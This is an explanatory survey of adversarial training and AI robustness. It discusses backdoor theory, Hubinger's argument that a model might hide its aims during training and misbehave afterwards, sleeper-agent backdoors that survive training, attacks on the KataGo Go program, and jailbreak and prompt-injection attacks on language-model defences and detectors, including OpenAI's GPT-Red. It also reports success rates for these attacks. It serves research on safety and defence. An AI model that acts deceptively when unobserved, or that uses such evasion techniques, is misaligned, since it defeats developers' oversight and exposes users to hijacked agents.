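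An attacker who controls only the labels of some training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that installing a backdoor this way means teaching the network a rule that recognises the attacker's triggers, the inputs that activate the backdoor. The attacker can install the backdoor only if training can learn the rule from that data, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that was impossible to recover. The theorem assumes that the defender has examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get.

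*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a different game, in which the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is as hard as learning it. When computing power is realistically limited, defence is easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to let an attacker disguise what a program does.

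### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The method builds on an older way of correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with n hours and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. We can find x + y by picking a random number u, having the program compute x + u and y − u, and then having it add the two results. Each of the three calls has at most a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given x and y directly.

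Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models. To label an input, they query the model on random inputs that are related to it but individually look like ordinary data. A malicious trainer cannot corrupt the model's answers on many such inputs without lowering its accuracy, which the customer can measure. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only near the original input, where the trainer may have corrupted every answer.

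The method requires no security assumptions about the model, but the correct answers must follow a known kind of pattern. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs or the proper responses to prompts follow such a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

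### The argument from inputs that nobody can produce

The hardness theorem and the backdoor constructions establish that certain networks exist, not that an honest developer's training would produce one. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, who both work on keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with their developers' intentions, were concerned with that possibility. Christiano made a distinction between honest mistakes, which users can tolerate, and "unacceptable" behaviour such as deceiving the people in charge. Hubinger's 2019 essay sets out why adversarial training might leave unacceptable behaviour in place. The argument has three premises:

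1. Adversarial training penalises a model only for failures that its search produces.
2. Some inputs that could cause a failure are infeasible to produce before the model is in use.
3. Training can result in a model that behaves well except on inputs like these.

If all three are true, a model can pass every test during training and still fail later.

The first premise is true of the penalty itself, but the benefit of training often extends further. For example, adversarially trained image classifiers resist attacks on many test images they were not trained on. The benefit is least likely to extend to failures that depend on a part of the network that is inactive throughout training, such as the hidden unit in the earlier small model, because training steps do not change that part. Wu and Hilton add that robustness to one search method generally transfers poorly to another, which is a reason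 not to rely on training to remove unfamiliar kinds of failure.

Hubinger supports the second premise with an example from Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number published as a factoring challenge, and nobody knows its two prime factors. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains those primes could check for them with one multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to trigger the failure. If someone later published the primes, they could appear in the model's input. The date is a more ordinary trigger. A tester can type a false date but cannot supply accurate news from ten years in the future.

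The premise is less obviously true of image classifiers, because a computer can produce any image in the perturbation set. But it may be infeasible to find an image that makes the classifier fail, as the first version of the 2022 backdoor shows.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Hubinger takes it seriously because a capable model might develop aims of its own, realise that it is in training, and behave well to prevent training from changing those aims. Such a model would look for signs that training was over. This is a hypothesis about what training could produce, and the first two premises do not make it likely. Training also gives no direct reward for a trigger that never fires. Kaneko's theorem does not settle whether the premise holds, because it concerns rules that a network learns from labelled examples of triggers, and this model would not be given such examples.

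A model of this kind could also fail at random without looking for any sign. Suppose it has equal numbers of steps in training and in use, and picks its failure rate to maximise its chance of getting through training cleanly and then misbehaving at least once. At the best rate, it has a 50% chance of getting through training cleanly and a 50% chance of misbehaving afterwards, so the plan works 25% of the time. Hubinger's calculation for random failures still applies if the model cannot distinguish inputs in training from inputs in use, but it gives no protection if the model can.

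A model with a clean test record can therefore still have a serious hidden failure, but we cannot infer from this argument how often training would produce such a failure. How much the argument matters for a particular model depends on whether that model can recognise tests and whether it tends to behave differently outside them.

### Searching descriptions and internal states

Christiano responded to the second premise with relaxed adversarial training, which makes the search easier. The attacker only has to describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than produce it. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description. Christiano set two conditions. A good model must be able to avoid misbehaving on every permitted description, and if a model would misbehave on one, the attacker must be able to find such a description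 easily. Permitting "an input that makes the model misbehave" would break the first condition, because any model would, by definition, misbehave on an input that fits that description.

Hubinger proposed weighting each description by how likely it is to come true. If there is a 10% chance that the described factors will appear in the model's input, and a 90% chance that the model will then misbehave, the estimated risk is 9%, and the model is trained to lower this estimate. Far-fetched descriptions add little to the estimated risk, so nobody has to list the permitted ones.

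The hard part is estimating the 90% without an example to run. The overseer would need to understand the model's internal workings well enough to predict what it would do, and a deceptive model might disguise those workings. Hubinger listed four other conditions: the overseer's risk estimates must be reliable, every serious risk must have some description that reveals it, the attacker must be able to find that description, and training must be able to find a model that the overseer can confidently approve.

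The overseer in this proposal is an enhanced version of the model, initially helped by people, so a flaw in the model could also affect its oversight. One safeguard would be to use an older, trusted version as the overseer, trace when any bad behaviour first appeared, and retrain from just before that point. This works only if the older version really is trustworthy and the newer one cannot yet deceive it.

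Latent adversarial training is a more concrete relaxation that searches the network's internal values directly. In the small model that PGD usually fails to break, the score falls by 30 times the hidden unit's output. A search that can set this output directly can lower the score by 1.5 just by raising the output to 0.05, and training then penalises the unit's effect. Similarly, a search might activate the part of a network that responds to the factors of RSA-2048, even if nobody knows them.

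But such a search can also reach states that no input produces. In the earlier network with margin 0.5 + h₁ − h₂, the two units always have the same value. An internal search that set h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1 would find a failure that cannot occur, and training the network to avoid it might make the network less accurate. A search confined to states close to those it has already seen may miss a trigger that has never been active.

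## Experiments on Go programs and language models

In the image experiments, researchers could limit how much an attacker changed an input, use gradients to find changes that increased the model's loss, and usually assume that the correct label stayed the same. Experiments on games and text lack some or all of these advantages, so a failed attack is harder to interpret.

### What changes when inputs are moves or text

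In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. An opponent may make any legal move, so robustness can't be defined over a small set of permitted changes to a normal game. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) instead defines it by whether a program avoids losing mistakes that a person would not make, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats the program, and whether more thinking time lets the program avoid losing to such an opponent. The last two criteria measure the computation needed to cause or avoid a failure, and a program can do well on them while still having many failures.

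Text has no agreed measure of distance either, and it is harder to search because replacing one word can change the model's response abruptly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, a standard attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per image when they trained on CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, so when one fails, that is only weak evidence that the model is robust.

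The rules of Go determine who has won, but a person or another model has to judge whether text is harmful. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same responses with two automatic judges. Under the first, which searched for standard refusal phrases, attacks succeeded on 16.8% of prompts for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the second, a language model, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

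Much of the difference came from punctuation. The first judge recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones, so it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks. Reclassifying those 49 lowers the success rate across the model's 250 responses from 40.8% to 21.2%. The definition of harm matters even more, because the second judge's 18.4% includes partly harmful answers, and only 0.4% of the model's responses counted as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not checked either judge against human labels.

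An automated attack makes such errors more likely to affect the result, because it keeps whichever attempt scores best. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 independent attempts that all fail will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time. Counting harmful answers as harmless is a problem for adversarial training, because the model learns nothing from failures that the judge misses.

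### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Self-play resembles adversarial training because each side tries to beat the other, but an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. The opponents could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients, so gradient masking could not have hindered them.

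The first opponent tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Its training took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could end the game, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version.

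Repeating the attack on the repaired program exposed a different weakness. The new opponent leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This opponent also beat KataGo when KataGo looked ahead. Researchers measure look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the GPU time used to train KataGo.

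Even amateurs beat the opponent at Go. But a Go expert on the research team learned its strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Their games against it were good evidence of how well KataGo plays against ordinary players, but weak evidence of how well it would play against an opponent trained to find its mistakes.

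### Adversarial training in Go

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing opponent soon won almost no games, including none of 50 in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half as long as before. The retrained opponent, still using a version of the ring attack, won 47% of 400 games against the adversarially trained KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

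Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training. They also tried two defences of their own. One alternated nine times between training the program and training its opponent, and the other replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer. New or retrained opponents beat every defence, though not always at high levels of search.

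| Defended program | Opponent | Program's visits | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Opponent from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
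| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack without rings gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, then uses a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recovering. Training the attacking program took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and the latest ring attack to its training in February 2024, but another ring attack beat the version from May.

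In each of the nine rounds, the program trained until its win rate against the latest opponent levelled off, and the opponent then trained against the improved program. The program played 18% of its games against the opponent and the rest against itself, so that it would still play well in normal games. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the opponent it was training on, but this did not protect it from the next one. The ninth opponent, which trained with 26% as much computation as the program, won 42% of games against the final program at 65,536 visits.

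The opponents from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the programs they were meant to beat, but the ninth opponent beat all three programs, even when they searched heavily. The earlier opponents' failures could therefore have been mistaken for evidence that the programs were robust. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those opponents had got stuck during training, much as PGD can stop at a poor local maximum.

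The nine rounds did make the program harder to beat. The separately trained opponent, which used less than 5% of the program's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original opponent had won 97% against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The ninth opponent's success at 65,536 visits shows that the 4% understates the program's weakness, because it measures only what one attacker could do.

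Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test whether convolutional networks caused the problem, perhaps by judging groups of stones too locally. They estimated that the new program played at the level of top human professionals when given 32,768 visits. The original ring opponent, which had never trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version did far better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training may be the cause.

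People can easily learn to defend against all the ring attacks, because the differences between the attacks hardly matter to a person. The programs seem to have learned defences against particular sizes, positions and arrangements of stones instead of the general idea. More training examples might eventually cover enough cases, and both groups of researchers leave that possibility open. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks used to find examples took 18 times as much computation as the defences, compared with about 7 times as much in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training.

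### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training on text without limiting how much an attacker could change. Their system took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce an injury to any character. A classifier with 304 million weights rejected any sentence it scored as too risky. The failures they studied were injuries that the classifier let through.

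Human contractors wrote stories that fooled the classifier, and other people judged whether an injury had really occurred. The researchers trained the classifier on these examples, then on automatic paraphrases of them, and finally on examples that contractors found with a special editing tool. The tool highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The average time needed to find a failure roughly doubled:

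| Contractors' method | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The improvement is larger than the statistical uncertainty in these times, but failures were still quick to find. In an eight-hour day, one person using the tool could expect to find about 18 failures instead of 37.

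Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 test examples with injuries. These failures are too few to show whether the failure rate changed, because two in 2,447 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The low rates also depended on a very cautious setting that made the classifiers reject about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections hardly affected the finished stories, since the system could keep generating sentences until one passed.

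A few months later, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that never, as far as they could tell, produced an injury, but random sampling still found failures. A researcher using the tool also took about 40 minutes to construct a graphic description of a death that the classifier gave only a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

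He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' methods. Many contractors had reused simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. Most of those examples were also borderline, because the contractors' instructions favoured a low risk score over a serious injury. A classifier could learn to give such examples higher risk scores without getting better at detecting injuries in general.

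The classifier had not learned its training examples well. When the team changed its threshold to reject only sentences it rated at least 50% likely to contain an injury, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training, although most such examples contained one. dmz therefore regarded the project as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, but not proof that adversarial training fails when done well. A larger classifier with more frequent updates might have performed better.

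### Attacks on twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teaming. The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to propose inputs by rewarding it for successful ones. The automated search used a language model to revise earlier attempts using feedback, with a limit of 800 queries. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

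For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. The table gives the share of test cases in which the automated attack eventually succeeded.

| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
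| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | 90% |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Separate detector | Model Armor | 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

These rates come from different tests and models, so they do not show which defence is stronger. The MELON result also assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works. When the attacker lacked that knowledge, the search succeeded in 76% of cases.

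Meta SecAlign gives the clearest view of what training achieved. Its developers adapted Llama-3.3-70B to resist prompt injections and reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a test in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. That test reuses a fixed set of attacks. On a subset of 80 AgentDojo cases, Nasr and colleagues compared the original model with the trained one:

| Model | One fixed attack | Automated search | Median queries to succeed |
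|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training greatly reduced the success of the fixed attack, but the search still succeeded almost every time, and the typical successful attack needed only 23 more queries. As in Go and the story filter, adversarial training made the attacker do more work but did not remove most of the failures.

GPT-5 Mini failed less often. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases without an added defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search would raise these rates considerably, but they did not test this. PIGuard also resisted attacks better than most defences, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

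The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because an attack could score well without defeating the defence. In a test of StruQ, for example, the automated attacker got a high score by repeating a piece of text, which exploited a known tendency of language models but was not meaningful evidence about the defence. The human competition also relied on automatic scoring, and human judges corrected some scoring decisions on appeal.

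### Why people found more failures than the search

Human participants defeated every challenge in the competition. They and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each challenge, while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. The results are good evidence that the search missed real failures, but weaker evidence that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

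The success rate per attempt was much lower than the success rate per challenge. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by MELON, 0.4% of people's submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without MELON. At a 0.4% success rate, 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from earlier ones and often try the same bad ideas. Even so, a low rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success.

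### Fixed attacks and searches during training

Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defences failed partly because they relied on fixed attacks. Developers collect or generate a set of harmful inputs and train a model to handle them. The model may then learn what those particular inputs have in common, such as their format or wording, and remain vulnerable to others. PGD training, by contrast, searches for new attacks on the current network at every step.

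According to Nasr and colleagues, only this second approach has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search. Their evidence comes from image classifiers. The nine-round Go experiment is an intermediate case because it repeatedly searched for new attacks, but in long rounds rather than at every training step. The program still failed against new opponents. Searching during training therefore seems better than relying on a fixed set of attacks, but it cannot make up for a search that misses important failures.

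The compute needed to generate attacks is a major obstacle to adversarial training of language models. Running GCG at full length once for each of 10,000 training prompts would take 2.56 billion queries. The language-model search that beat Llama-3.3-70B in a median of 14 queries is more promising, although the models that propose and score the attempts also use compute for each query.

### Training on embeddings and internal states

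Searching over a language model's embeddings takes less computation than searching over text. An embedding is the list of numbers into which the model first converts each token. An attack can adjust these numbers in small gradient steps, as PGD adjusts pixels, and training can then teach the model to respond safely to the altered embeddings. An attack with ten steps needs ten rounds of computation per prompt, compared with 256,000 queries for GCG.

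The disadvantage is that most altered embeddings do not correspond to any text. Suppose each embedding were a single number and three tokens had the values 0, 1 and 2. An attack that can move the middle token by up to 0.3 never reaches another token, so its failure does not show that the model can withstand replacing one token with another. If the limit rises to 1, the attack can reach both neighbours, but it can also reach 0.5, which no user could enter. Training the model to behave well at 0.5 may waste effort or make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

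Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to later internal states and has the same drawback. Tseng and colleagues suggest using it to reduce the resources needed to find attacks in Go, though they did not try it.

Circuit Breakers, one of the trained defences in the 2025 tests, also works on internal states. It teaches a model to divert its processing when those states indicate harmful content. Two attacks have defeated it. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler slightly modified the embedding attack from the defence's original evaluation and succeeded in 100% of cases on both released models. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, which users of a public chatbot do not have. But the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues used only text and also reached a 100% success rate.

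Derya and Sunar retested JBShield, a detector that checks a model's internal states for signs of a jailbreak. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings. A new attack designed to avoid the detector had an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Adding JBShield's second component, which is meant to make the model respond safely, reduced the highest rate to 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not stop the attack.

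Derya and Sunar's replacement detector compares internal states at several layers with those from ordinary and harmful prompts, and it needs no examples of jailbreaks. When they designed an attack against it, the best version succeeded in only 7% of cases and took 13 times as much computation. This is promising, but outside researchers need to confirm the 7% figure, because Derya and Sunar designed both the defence and its strongest test. They also report that other attacks have defeated detectors based on similar statistics.

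### Training against a planted trigger

In all these experiments, the researchers could find some of the failures they wanted to remove. Hubinger and others studied a harder case in 2024. They trained language models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared in the input, then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training. The models kept the bad behaviour and became better at recognising the real trigger.

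This outcome is consistent with the training objective. Suppose a model misbehaves both on its trigger and on inputs that resemble it, and the search finds only the lookalikes. Training can then reduce the loss to zero either by removing the bad behaviour or by teaching the model to ignore the lookalikes, which leaves the real trigger working. A later test that used only lookalikes would find no failures, so the problem could wrongly appear solved.

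The experiment produced the outcome Hubinger had warned of in a 2019 essay. The researchers put the unwanted behaviour into the model themselves, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training often creates it. Developers still have reason to be cautious when a model stops failing their tests after adversarial training, because it may have learned to show the behaviour on fewer inputs rather than lost it.

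## Evidence from language models in public use

Companies now adversarially train language models that the public uses, and publish some of the results. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which someone uses text to make a model follow instructions they have no authority to give. In a direct injection, the user tries to override rules set by the developer or by the business running the service. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injections are especially dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that it acts through tools, because a hijacked agent can send files or spend money.

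### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other language models. According to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, it started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. It learned by playing against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time. Each round had six steps:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal (such as deleting a folder or sending out a secret key) and a place where GPT-Red may insert text.
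2. GPT-Red usually sees the user's last message and the original content at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises, within a limited number of tries.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task.
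6. Training adjusts both models so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

In an indirect attack, GPT-Red could change one tool result, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files. It could not change the user's standing instructions to the agent, and some tasks also limited the length or format of the attack. Without such rules, GPT-Red could have won by editing text that no real attacker controls. Rewarding the defender for completing the task prevents a similar shortcut, in which the model resists injections in email by ignoring every email and becomes useless as an assistant.

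In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared attackers that kept learning with attackers whose weights stayed fixed. Defenders trained against the learning attackers became the most resistant to attacks held back for testing. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist that approach. An attacker that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so GPT-Red faced many defenders.

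Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), so GPT-5.6 seems to have learned from an attacker that did not adapt in response. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

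### What the success rates count

OpenAI's main results come from different tests, and they count different things.

| Test | Model attacked | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest scenarios, attacked by GPT-Red | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 84% broken |
| Contest scenarios, attacked by people | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 13% broken |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts | 0.05% succeeded |
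| Indirect-injection exercise | GPT-5.6 | Attempts | Under 4% succeeded |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-5.6 | Attacks | Under 23% succeeded |
| Held-out attacks and settings | GPT-5.6 | Average rate of resistance | 50% to 89% resisted |

The fall from 84% to under 4% exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded and the second is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts in every scenario would break about 46% of the scenarios.

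The scenarios in the first two rows come from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. GPT-Red could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing, and much better when it could test first. GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes partly from this testing and partly from its training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

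The 0.05% is an average over direct injections of every strength. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that some of the strongest attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-5, released in August 2025, and under 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. One technique plants text that imitates the model's own reasoning notes. GPT-5.1 resisted it 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 95.9%, so training greatly reduced at least one known weakness.

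The held-out tests are better evidence that resistance extends beyond the training examples. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also tested it on whole groups of tasks kept out of training, including all those in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attempts in each test, but between 11% and nearly 50% succeeded. Grading errors may account for some of these successes.

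OpenAI built the attacker, the tests and the model, and GPT-5.6 may have learned to recognise patterns in this one attacker's attacks. In Go, newly trained opponents exposed this kind of weakness. Wallace and colleagues report no equivalent test with a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

### From one attempt to thousands

As in the human competition described earlier, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to succeed eventually, even with a low success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, a rate of 0.05% would give a 1 − 0.9995ⁿ chance of at least one success in n attempts, which is about 39% for 1,000 attempts and 99.3% for 10,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the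 most capable version. At that rate, an attacker would need far fewer attempts, and 19 independent ones would be slightly more likely than not to include a success.

The formula's estimate can be too high or too low because real attempts are not independent. Suppose that one scenario in 200 is weak, and that attacks work one time in ten there and never anywhere else. The average success rate is still 0.05%. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario has only about a 0.5% chance of success, because the scenario is probably not the weak one, but an attacker who knows which scenario is weak has a better than even chance with seven attempts.

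In published tests with repeated attempts, the tester acts much like the first of these attackers. The figures below come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the rest.

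| Model | Success in one attempt | Success in repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The gap is widest at 100 attempts, probably because the easy cases have already failed by then and the hard ones remain.

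Attackers who learn from each reply can do better than the formula predicts. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that, against GPT-5.4, single prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time and conversations succeeded 24.7% of the time. The conversations averaged about five prompts, and with five independent attempts at 2.7%, the chance of at least one success would be only 13%. The comparison is rough, since the two tests used different prompts and each model had only about 100 conversations. But OpenAI used early versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.4, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has been trained less on multi-turn attacks.

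### Measuring the attacker's effort

Jailbreak attempts also differ in how much work they take. Security engineers have long rated a system by its work factor, the computation an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to jailbreaks in *Risk Under Pressure*. They count the arithmetic operations used by the model under attack, by any model that writes the attacks, and by the judge that scores the answers. Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. They then plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation used, and find the average computation at which half have succeeded.

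The table gives that point in trillions of operations for three attacks. GCG is the gradient attack on text described earlier. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the prompt after each refusal. The third attack picks from eight stock templates.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
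| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Templates broke both Qwen2.5 models almost every time within ten attempts (99% and 94%). These success rates suggest that the models are about equally weak, but the larger one took nearly three times as much computation to break. Under GCG the difference in computation was twentyfold, but much of that comes from the larger model's size, since it has 14 times as many weights and each query takes correspondingly more computation. An attacker would choose templates anyway, because they took the least computation against every model in the table.

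Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with PAIR and templates but easier to break with GCG. The "not reached" entry is weak evidence of resistance, since Ehghaghi and colleagues ran every attack for only ten steps and GCG normally runs for 500.

They argue that defenders should try to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers instead of seeking perfect robustness. This makes sense when each attack has to recover its own cost. It offers less protection when an attacker can find one jailbreak and reuse or share it.

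In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding reusable jailbreaks. It combined known techniques automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. Finding one that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

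FAR.AI calls this result "not a certificate of safety". The prices are based on an attacker who puts in little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An organised group could also easily afford $14,000. The result can't be credited to GPT-Red's training alone, because FAR.AI tested whole systems, including the filters around each model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to the model, describes a jailbreak test without most of those safeguards. At its lowest reasoning setting, the updated model did about as well as its recent predecessors.

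### Attacks from outside the company

Gray Swan's tests also provide the most direct outside check on how well GPT-5.6 resists prompt injections. Anthropic published the results in the system card for Opus 5, its report on that model's tests. Gray Swan's benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Its results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 differ sharply from OpenAI's own.

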